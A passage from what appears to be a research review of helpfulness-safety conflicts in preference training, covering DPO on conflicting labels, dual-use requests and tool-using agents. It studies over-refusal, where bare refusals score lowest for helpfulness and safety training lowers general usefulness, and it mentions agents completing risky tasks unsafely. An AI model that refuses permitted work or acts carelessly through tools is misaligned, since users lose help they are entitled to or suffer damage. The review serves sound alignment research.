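Both matched models usually gave safe responses, so most comparisons were probably between two safe responses. Much of the gain may therefore come from replacing blunt refusals with useful ones, like moving from B to C in the wasp example. The automated scores fit this explanation. On malicious prompts, the safe responses of the model with the new training scored more than one point higher for helpfulness than the other model's, on a four-point scale where a bare refusal scores 1, safety education scores 2 and a concrete alternative can score 3.

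### Why trained models can still face a ceiling

In *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue that some prompts limit how helpful a safe response can be. They had a model write 16, 32 and 64 responses to each safety prompt from *Safe RLHF*. A language model scored helpfulness from 1 to 5, and a separate classifier judged safety. More than 30% of the responses received the lowest helpfulness score, and they report that sampling more responses did not raise the limit.

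The scoring rules explain part of this result. The judge had to ignore safety when scoring helpfulness and give a 1 to any response with no useful information, so a bare refusal scores 1 almost by definition. The stable distribution of scores is weak evidence of a ceiling, because the share of low scores should stay about the same however many responses the same model writes. A better test would be whether the most helpful safe response to each prompt improves as the model makes more attempts.

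Huang and colleagues also trained models on the sampled responses:

| Training | Harmless responses | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| Safety only | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| Helpfulness only | 30.0% | 68.3% |
| Both goals, one after the other | 97.5–99.8% | 34.4–46.4% |
| Both goals together | 99.4–99.6% | 53.0–54.4% |

Training on both goals improved both scores over the starting model, but helpfulness stayed well below the 68.3% reached by training on helpfulness alone. The researchers measured harmlessness on dangerous requests and helpfulness on everyday ones. The gap therefore shows that safety training can make a model less useful in general, but it doesn't show that any particular request lacks an answer that is both safe and helpful.

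Their own method achieved larger joint gains in helpfulness and safety by rewriting safety prompts to include an unrelated harmless request, so the model could help with one part and refuse the other. This produces useful training data, but not a better answer to the original dangerous request.

Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, found a similar pattern in agents, models that act through tools. The study used ToolEmu, a set of 144 simulated tasks. Most are legitimate requests that are risky to carry out carelessly, such as freeing disk space without deleting important files. Language models scored each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and, separately, for helpfulness.

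Plaut collected attempts from 27 model configurations and turned them into preference pairs. He then used DPO to train four open-weight models on safety alone, on helpfulness alone, on one after the other (in both orders), or on both together. He tested them on tasks they hadn't seen in training, using a different judge from the one that labelled their training data.

Trained models that gained more in safety tended to lose more in helpfulness, and a straight line explained 77% of the variation. A model trained on both goals together fell on the same line.

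The attempts used to build the training data showed no such relationship (R² = 0.01). Typical scores for different kinds of behaviour explain why:

| Behaviour | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses the task | 3 | 0 |
| Completes the task unsafely | 0–1 | 3 |
| Offers the user clear options without acting | 3 | 2 |
| Gathers information to find a safe approach, then acts | 3 | 3 |

The last behaviour is the agents' equivalent of response D. Some models scored well on both goals across the whole benchmark. GPT-5, for example, averaged 2.62 for safety and 2.49 for helpfulness with one judge, and 2.28 and 2.66 with the other. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the four models Plaut trained, scored lower on both goals with both judges before its training.

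These tasks do have strategies that are both safe and helpful, so a lack of them cannot explain the negative relationship. The trained models failed to learn these strategies, even though the data for combined training should have favoured them. That dataset included a pair of attempts only if their averages of the two scores differed by at least two points. Each score runs from 0 to 3, so the preferred attempt had to be better on both goals.

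Plaut does not determine the cause. The combined datasets may have been too small, with only 2,093 or 3,580 pairs, depending on the judge, compared with more than 10,000 in each single-goal dataset. DPO may also be poorly suited to the problem, or the four models may not have been capable enough to copy the better strategies. The study covers only one training method and one benchmark.

### Which requests have a safe and useful answer?

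Yuan and colleagues taught their model to choose among three kinds of response:

- A direct answer, when the request is harmless.
- A safe completion, which gives general guidance and leaves out dangerous details, when the policy restricts the content without banning it.
- A refusal with alternatives, when the model cannot safely meet even part of the request.

For harmless requests, a good direct answer can beat both responses in a conflicting pair. But if someone asks for something like bomb-making instructions, a response becomes more dangerous the more fully it complies. If helpfulness means compliance, this trade-off is real, and sampling more responses won't remove it.

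Requests between these extremes are often *dual-use*, meaning that the same information could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSafeIntent*, studied them with 115 sets of prompts based partly on topics from PKU-SafeRLHF. Each set contains a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version of the same task. The researchers tested 20 models and sorted the responses to the dual-use versions by approach:

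| Approach | Share of responses | Judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Turns the request into a safer task and gives concrete help | 54.18% | 18.65% |
| Stays on the original topic but answers in general terms | 22.01% | 58.14% |
| Answers the original request directly | 21.60% | 52.06% |

Almost all the remaining responses were refusals. Leaving out detail did not make answers safer on average, perhaps because a general explanation can still reveal a useful weakness or strategy. Changing the task worked much better, although models may have done this mostly for requests that were easier to answer safely.

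Safe answers to dual-use requests can also be useful. When a model answered both the benign and the dual-use version of a request safely, its helpfulness was only 0.04 lower for the dual-use version, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rewording the requests showed that models were often capable of answering safely. In about a quarter of cases, the same model answered some wordings of a dual-use request safely and others unsafely.

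A language model graded all these responses, and it was least reliable on the dual-use ones. Its harm scores for these differed from those of four human annotators by an average of 0.78 points on a 0-to-3 scale, compared with 0.56 between a single annotator's scores and the average of the other three.

Refusing is not always the safest option. Huang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that improving helpfulness need not reduce harmlessness, or the reverse. Their example is a mental health emergency, in which either a harmful answer or a refusal could make the person's symptoms worse. A supportive answer could then be both more helpful and safer than a refusal. They base their argument on earlier research and report no new measurements.

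None of these studies measures how common each kind of request is among conflicting pairs. *OpenSafeIntent* fixes the mix by design, with one benign prompt, one malicious prompt and five wordings of a dual-use prompt in each set. Yuan and colleagues sorted about 9,000 safety-related ChatGPT prompts into the same three categories and reported how models performed within each, but they didn't report how common each category was.

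Even those proportions would not be enough to answer the question, because one response to a malicious request can still be both more helpful and safer than a harmful one, as the warning was in PKU-SafeRLHF's bribery pair.

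## Does removing the conflicting pairs improve training?

Removing conflicting pairs helps in some experiments and hurts in others. Li and colleagues got better models from training sets with fewer conflicts, while Vu and colleagues got lower scores when they excluded conflicting pairs. The studies differ in what replaced the removed pairs and in whether the model trained on one label per pair or both.

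### What removal should do to noise and to real conflicts

If the more helpful response were always the safer one, every conflicting pair would contain exactly one wrong label. If annotators also made errors at the rates estimated for *Safe RLHF*, about 19% for helpfulness and 21% for safety, removing the conflicting pairs would leave 68% of the data and raise the share of correct labels from 80% to 94%. Almost no information would be lost, because two opposing labels with similar error rates give almost no evidence about which response is better.

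If the conflicts reflect a real trade-off, both labels are correct, and removing the conflicting pairs discards information about how the two goals differ. The remaining data might include many pairs in which a clear, safe answer beats a confused, dangerous one, but none that compare a full answer with a refusal.

### Why two equally weighted losses cancel

DPO starts with a model identical to its reference copy, so the model's implicit scores give each response in a pair a 50% chance of winning. Let q be that chance for response A. A label favouring A pushes q up with a strength of 1 − q, and a label favouring B pushes it down with a strength of q. If the helpfulness label favours A and has weight w, and the harmlessness label favours B and has weight 1 − w, then:

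net push towards A = w(1 − q) − (1 − w)q = w − q

| q | Helpfulness label, towards A | Harmlessness label, towards B | Net push with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | None |
| 70% | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.20 towards B |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.40 towards B |

With equal weights, the pair has no effect on the first training step. If other pairs later move q away from 50%, this pair pulls it back toward 50%. A conflicting pair therefore trains the model to have no preference between the two responses, which removing the pair would not do.

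At the start of training, both losses equal 0.69, and only their gradients, the directions in which they push the model, are opposite. Li and colleagues loosely describe the losses themselves as exact opposites.

If the weights are unequal, with w at 0.7 for example, a conflicting pair pulls q towards 70%. When both labels favour A, the net push is 1 − q whatever the weights are. In this method, the weights matter only on conflicting pairs, so a developer who removes those pairs can no longer use the weights to choose a balance between the goals.

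### Equal-sized training sets with more or fewer conflicts

Li and colleagues built equal-sized training sets in which 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of the pairs conflicted. They used the helpfulness and harmlessness labels from PKU-SafeRLHF-10K, and correctness and verbosity labels from HelpSteer. They then trained Alpaca-7B with two methods:

- DPO soups trains one model per goal and averages the models' parameters in chosen proportions.
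- MODPO trains a DPO model on one goal and uses its scores to adjust the loss for the other.

Different proportions or weights give different models, whose scores trace an estimated Pareto front. With both methods and both datasets, the front fell as the share of conflicts rose. It fell more for helpfulness and harmlessness than for correctness and verbosity. With 90% conflicts, DPO soups did little better than the model before preference training. Llama-2-7B showed the same pattern when trained with DPO soups on the safety data. The paper shows these results in graphs, without exact figures.

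The experiment replaced agreeing pairs with conflicting ones, which is different from just removing conflicting pairs. The 0% set had ten times as many agreeing pairs as the 90% set, so the front would probably have fallen even if the conflicting pairs had no effect. Adding conflicting pairs to a fixed number of agreeing ones would show whether they do harm. Filtering the conflicting pairs out of PKU-SafeRLHF-10K leaves a developer with less than half of the data and no replacements. Li and colleagues reject simple removal for this reason and construct better responses instead.

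Fewer conflicts also narrowed the range over which the researchers could steer the model from one goal to the other. They suggest this happened because the data had become less varied. A simpler explanation is that without conflicts, the two goals have identical labels, so DPO soups trains nearly the same model twice, and averaging the two models in different proportions changes little.

### Excluding conflicts at the same labelling cost

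Vu and colleagues compared their selection method, OGC-DPO, with a version that excluded conflicting pairs and used the same budget for other pairs. Excluding the conflicting pairs lowered the average reward in all nine combinations of three models and three datasets.

The drop was largest on PKU-SafeRLHF prompts with Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.2-3B, and smaller on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer. Its exact size appears only in a bar chart. For comparison, the full method beat random selection by 1.35 points with Qwen3.5-9B on PKU-SafeRLHF prompts (10.72 against 9.37). On UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, where average rewards ranged from 67 to 81, it led by at most 0.65 points.

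The average reward combines helpfulness and harmlessness scores, which may not be on comparable scales. In the paper's examples, harmlessness scores vary much more than helpfulness scores, so they could dominate the average. The comparison with the exclusion version has no separate results for helpfulness and harmlessness.

The result may also be specific to this selection method. OGC-DPO selects labels that contradict the model's current preferences, so a version without conflicting pairs has to use labels with a smaller predicted effect on the model. Training on randomly chosen pairs, with and without conflicts, would better test what the conflicts themselves contribute.

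### Informative and uninformative conflicts

Vu and colleagues argue that filters discard both useful and useless conflicts. Their examples include two useful and two useless conflicts from PKU-SafeRLHF prompts. A positive gap below means the first response scored higher.

| Request | First response | Second response | Helpfulness gap | Harmlessness gap | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
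| A senator's home address | Gives an address | Refuses | +10.09 | −45.38 | Informative |
| Help with a phishing website | Refuses but offers legitimate help | Refuses | +16.87 | −6.19 | Informative |
| Using emotional manipulation "safely" | Refuses | Refuses | +1.98 | −2.62 | Uninformative |
| A senator's home address | Refuses | Refuses | −0.25 | +2.69 | Uninformative |

In the last row, the helpfulness label is close to a coin toss. Vu and colleagues drew each label at random, using the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the score gap into a probability. A gap of 0.25 gives the higher-scoring response only a 56% chance of being preferred. The two labels would therefore conflict only about 55% of the time, even though the scores always conflict.

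In the manipulation example, the labels would conflict about 83% of the time, so most of the disagreement is repeatable. But both responses are bare refusals, so neither label could train the model to offer a safe alternative.

The phishing example also shows a limit of DPO, which uses only which response was preferred and not by how much. The large gap in helpfulness therefore counts the same as the smaller gap in harmlessness. With equal weights, training on both labels would push the model towards having no preference between the two responses, although most developers would want the first.

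The researchers constructed these examples from the trained models' responses and set no cutoff between the two kinds. They did not test removing only the uninformative conflicts. Their experiment therefore supports keeping conflicting pairs as a group, but does not show that the useful ones can be identified in advance.

### Selecting pairs on which the goals agree

Other researchers have had success with filtering. Xu, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Consistency*, looked for training examples that reduce conflicts between goals. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, tested how conflicts affect ordinary DPO and whether selecting pairs helps.

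Each pair in their data had only one label, for a randomly chosen attribute such as honesty or helpfulness. They counted a conflict when that label contradicted the overall preference. They made versions of UltraFeedback with 10%, 20% and 30% conflicts by choosing some attributes more often than others. To select pairs, they trained small reward models to estimate the missing labels for the other attributes, then kept the pairs where those estimates most strongly supported the recorded label.

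The table gives win rates against GPT-4, adjusted for response length, for Llama-3.1-8B. The model scored 14.00 before preference training.

| Training data | 10% conflicts | 30% conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 21.14 | 16.44 |
| A random 30% of pairs | 19.56 | 18.82 |
| The 30% with the strongest agreement | 26.11 | 24.71 |

Ordinary DPO did worse as conflicts increased, and training on the selected pairs gave much better results. But removing conflicts probably accounts for only part of that improvement. Relabelling every pair by its average rating across attributes raised the score only from 21.14 to 22.21. Selection raised it to 26.11, perhaps because it also kept the pairs with the clearest difference in quality.

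Training on the most conflicting pairs made models worse. In a test on sales scripts for the shopping platform Taobao, training on the 30% of pairs with the strongest conflicts gave a score of 0.48, where 1 means equal to the starting model. Training on the 30% with the strongest agreement gave 1.43.

These results provide little evidence about a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. The data have no harmlessness labels, and Zhang and colleagues define conflicts as mainly a problem of data quality rather than of incompatible goals. Their tests also scored overall quality, so training on a label that correctly marks the more verbose answer will lower the score if that answer is worse overall.

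### When a preference contradicts a separate score

*When Scores Conflict with Preferences* (Liu and Yan, 2026) compares preferences with a separate criterion, such as correctness or length. A pair conflicts if the preferred response does worse on the criterion. Liu and Yan trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with different average weights on the conflicting pairs, from 0 (removed) to 1 (ordinary DPO).

They measured preference learning as the probability that the model favours the preferred response in its training pairs. The "gain kept" below, calculated from their results, is the improvement as a share of ordinary DPO's improvement. The last three columns give the change in average length or in the probability of a wrong answer.

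| Data and criterion | Conflicting pairs | Gain kept, removed | Gain kept, half weight | Change, removed | Change, half weight | Change, full weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, shorter answers | 57% | 31% | 86% | −46 characters | −15 | +20 |
| TL;DR, shorter summaries | 58% | Below start | 98% | −5.1 characters | +0.3 | +1.0 |
| GSM8K, correct answers | 71% | 7% | 81% | −13.8 points | +2.9 | +5.9 |
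| ARC, correct answers | 58% | 37% | 90% | −11.6 points | −0.6 | +1.9 |
| Math-Calc, correct answers | 56% | 41% | 88% | −13.6 points | 0.0 | +2.6 |

Removing the conflicting pairs improved the criterion every time but lost most of the preference learning. Giving them half weight kept most of the learning and limited the damage to the criterion.

Some of what models failed to learn after filtering was not useful. In GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, the preferred solution was the one with the more detailed explanation, but its answer was wrong in 71% of pairs. A model that learns to favour the preferred solution in those pairs learns to favour detailed wrong answers, and preventing this is a benefit of filtering.

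Liu and Yan also estimate before training how much weight the conflicting pairs can have without making the criterion worse:

break-even weight = total improvement across agreeing pairs / total worsening across conflicting pairs

The formula gives 0.71 for HelpSteer2, close to the 0.76 at which length stopped falling in the experiment, and 0.80 for Math-Calc, where the observed value was 0.50. When the criterion is a matter of degree, as length is, Liu and Yan's method most reduces the weight of the most severe conflicts, which Vu and colleagues would often keep as informative. The two recommendations differ because Liu and Yan treat the criterion as a limit to protect, while Vu and colleagues try to improve every goal.

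In the control dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, only 2.5% of the 73,907 pairs conflicted, and changing their weight made almost no difference. This rate is far below the 53.83% in PKU-SafeRLHF-10K, partly because Liu and Yan compare helpfulness preferences with a safety score for each response and count pairs with equal safety scores as agreeing. With so few conflicting pairs, the control cannot show what would happen if a developer removed half of a dataset.

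### Why the experiments disagree

| Experiment | Source of the labels | Labels per pair in training | Change in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | People | Two | Agreeing pairs replaced conflicting ones |
| Vu and colleagues | Reward models | One or more | Other selected pairs replaced conflicting ones |
| Zhang and colleagues, conflict levels | GPT-4 | One | Different attributes supplied the labels |
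| Liu and Yan | People, a reward model or fixed rules | One | Conflicting pairs lost weight, with no replacements |

Cancellation requires two opposing labels on the same pair. OGC-DPO collects each label separately, so some of its conflicting pairs may have only a helpfulness label or only a harmlessness label. The study's other selection methods give indirect evidence that having both labels matters. Random selection also collected labels separately, and only about seven pairs per round would have received both. ActiveDPO and APO, two methods from earlier research, collected both labels for every pair they chose. On PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, random selection achieved a higher average reward than either method with all three models. But ActiveDPO and APO also covered half as many pairs and chose them differently, so cancellation is only one possible explanation.

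Training results also depend on how a method combines the losses. Vu and colleagues used a rule from *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026), which adjusts the average gradient to help goals that would otherwise fall behind. The adjustment is proportional to the average gradient, so it has no effect on a single pair whose two gradients cancel exactly, but it can help when a batch contains different pairs for each goal.

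*Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) gives a cleaner comparison because it tested several training methods on the same pairs, all with conflicting helpfulness and honesty labels. Ordinary DPO lowered the helpfulness score from 0.58 to 0.34 and the honesty score from 0.30 to 0.07. A model with a separate output layer for each goal improved both scores, to 0.61 and 0.35 when the researchers combined the layers. DPO soups did about as well. If the conflicting labels had simply cancelled out, ordinary DPO would have stayed near its starting scores, so some other effect must have contributed to the drop.

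*Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (2025) reports a similar result for image generation. Ordinary DPO did 11.5% worse when trained only on conflicting pairs than when trained on a random sample. A method that gave the model the qualities each image had won on scored 77.0 with only conflicting pairs, compared with 66.7 for ordinary DPO on random pairs. The conflicting labels were useful when the model was also given the goal each one described.

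Filtering a dataset also cannot prevent conflicts among responses a model generates later. *GD²PO* (2026) found that helpfulness and safety rewards kept conflicting throughout reinforcement learning, whereas conflicts in some other tasks faded early.

### Why a drop in performance does not show that labels are wrong

Accurate labels can reduce performance if the training method treats labels for different attributes as judgments of the same thing. Zhang and colleagues raised the conflict level from 10% to 30% solely by changing which attributes supplied the labels. Each label still recorded the preferred response on its own attribute, yet ordinary DPO's score fell from 21.14 to 16.44.

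An improvement from keeping conflicting pairs does not show that the labels are right. Vu and colleagues used the same reward models to label the training pairs and to score the results. If the cost model wrongly treats a factual answer about Silk Road as unsafe, a model that learns to avoid such answers will get a higher harmlessness score. Human evaluation of the responses could expose that mistake, but only relabeling the original pairs would show which labels were wrong.
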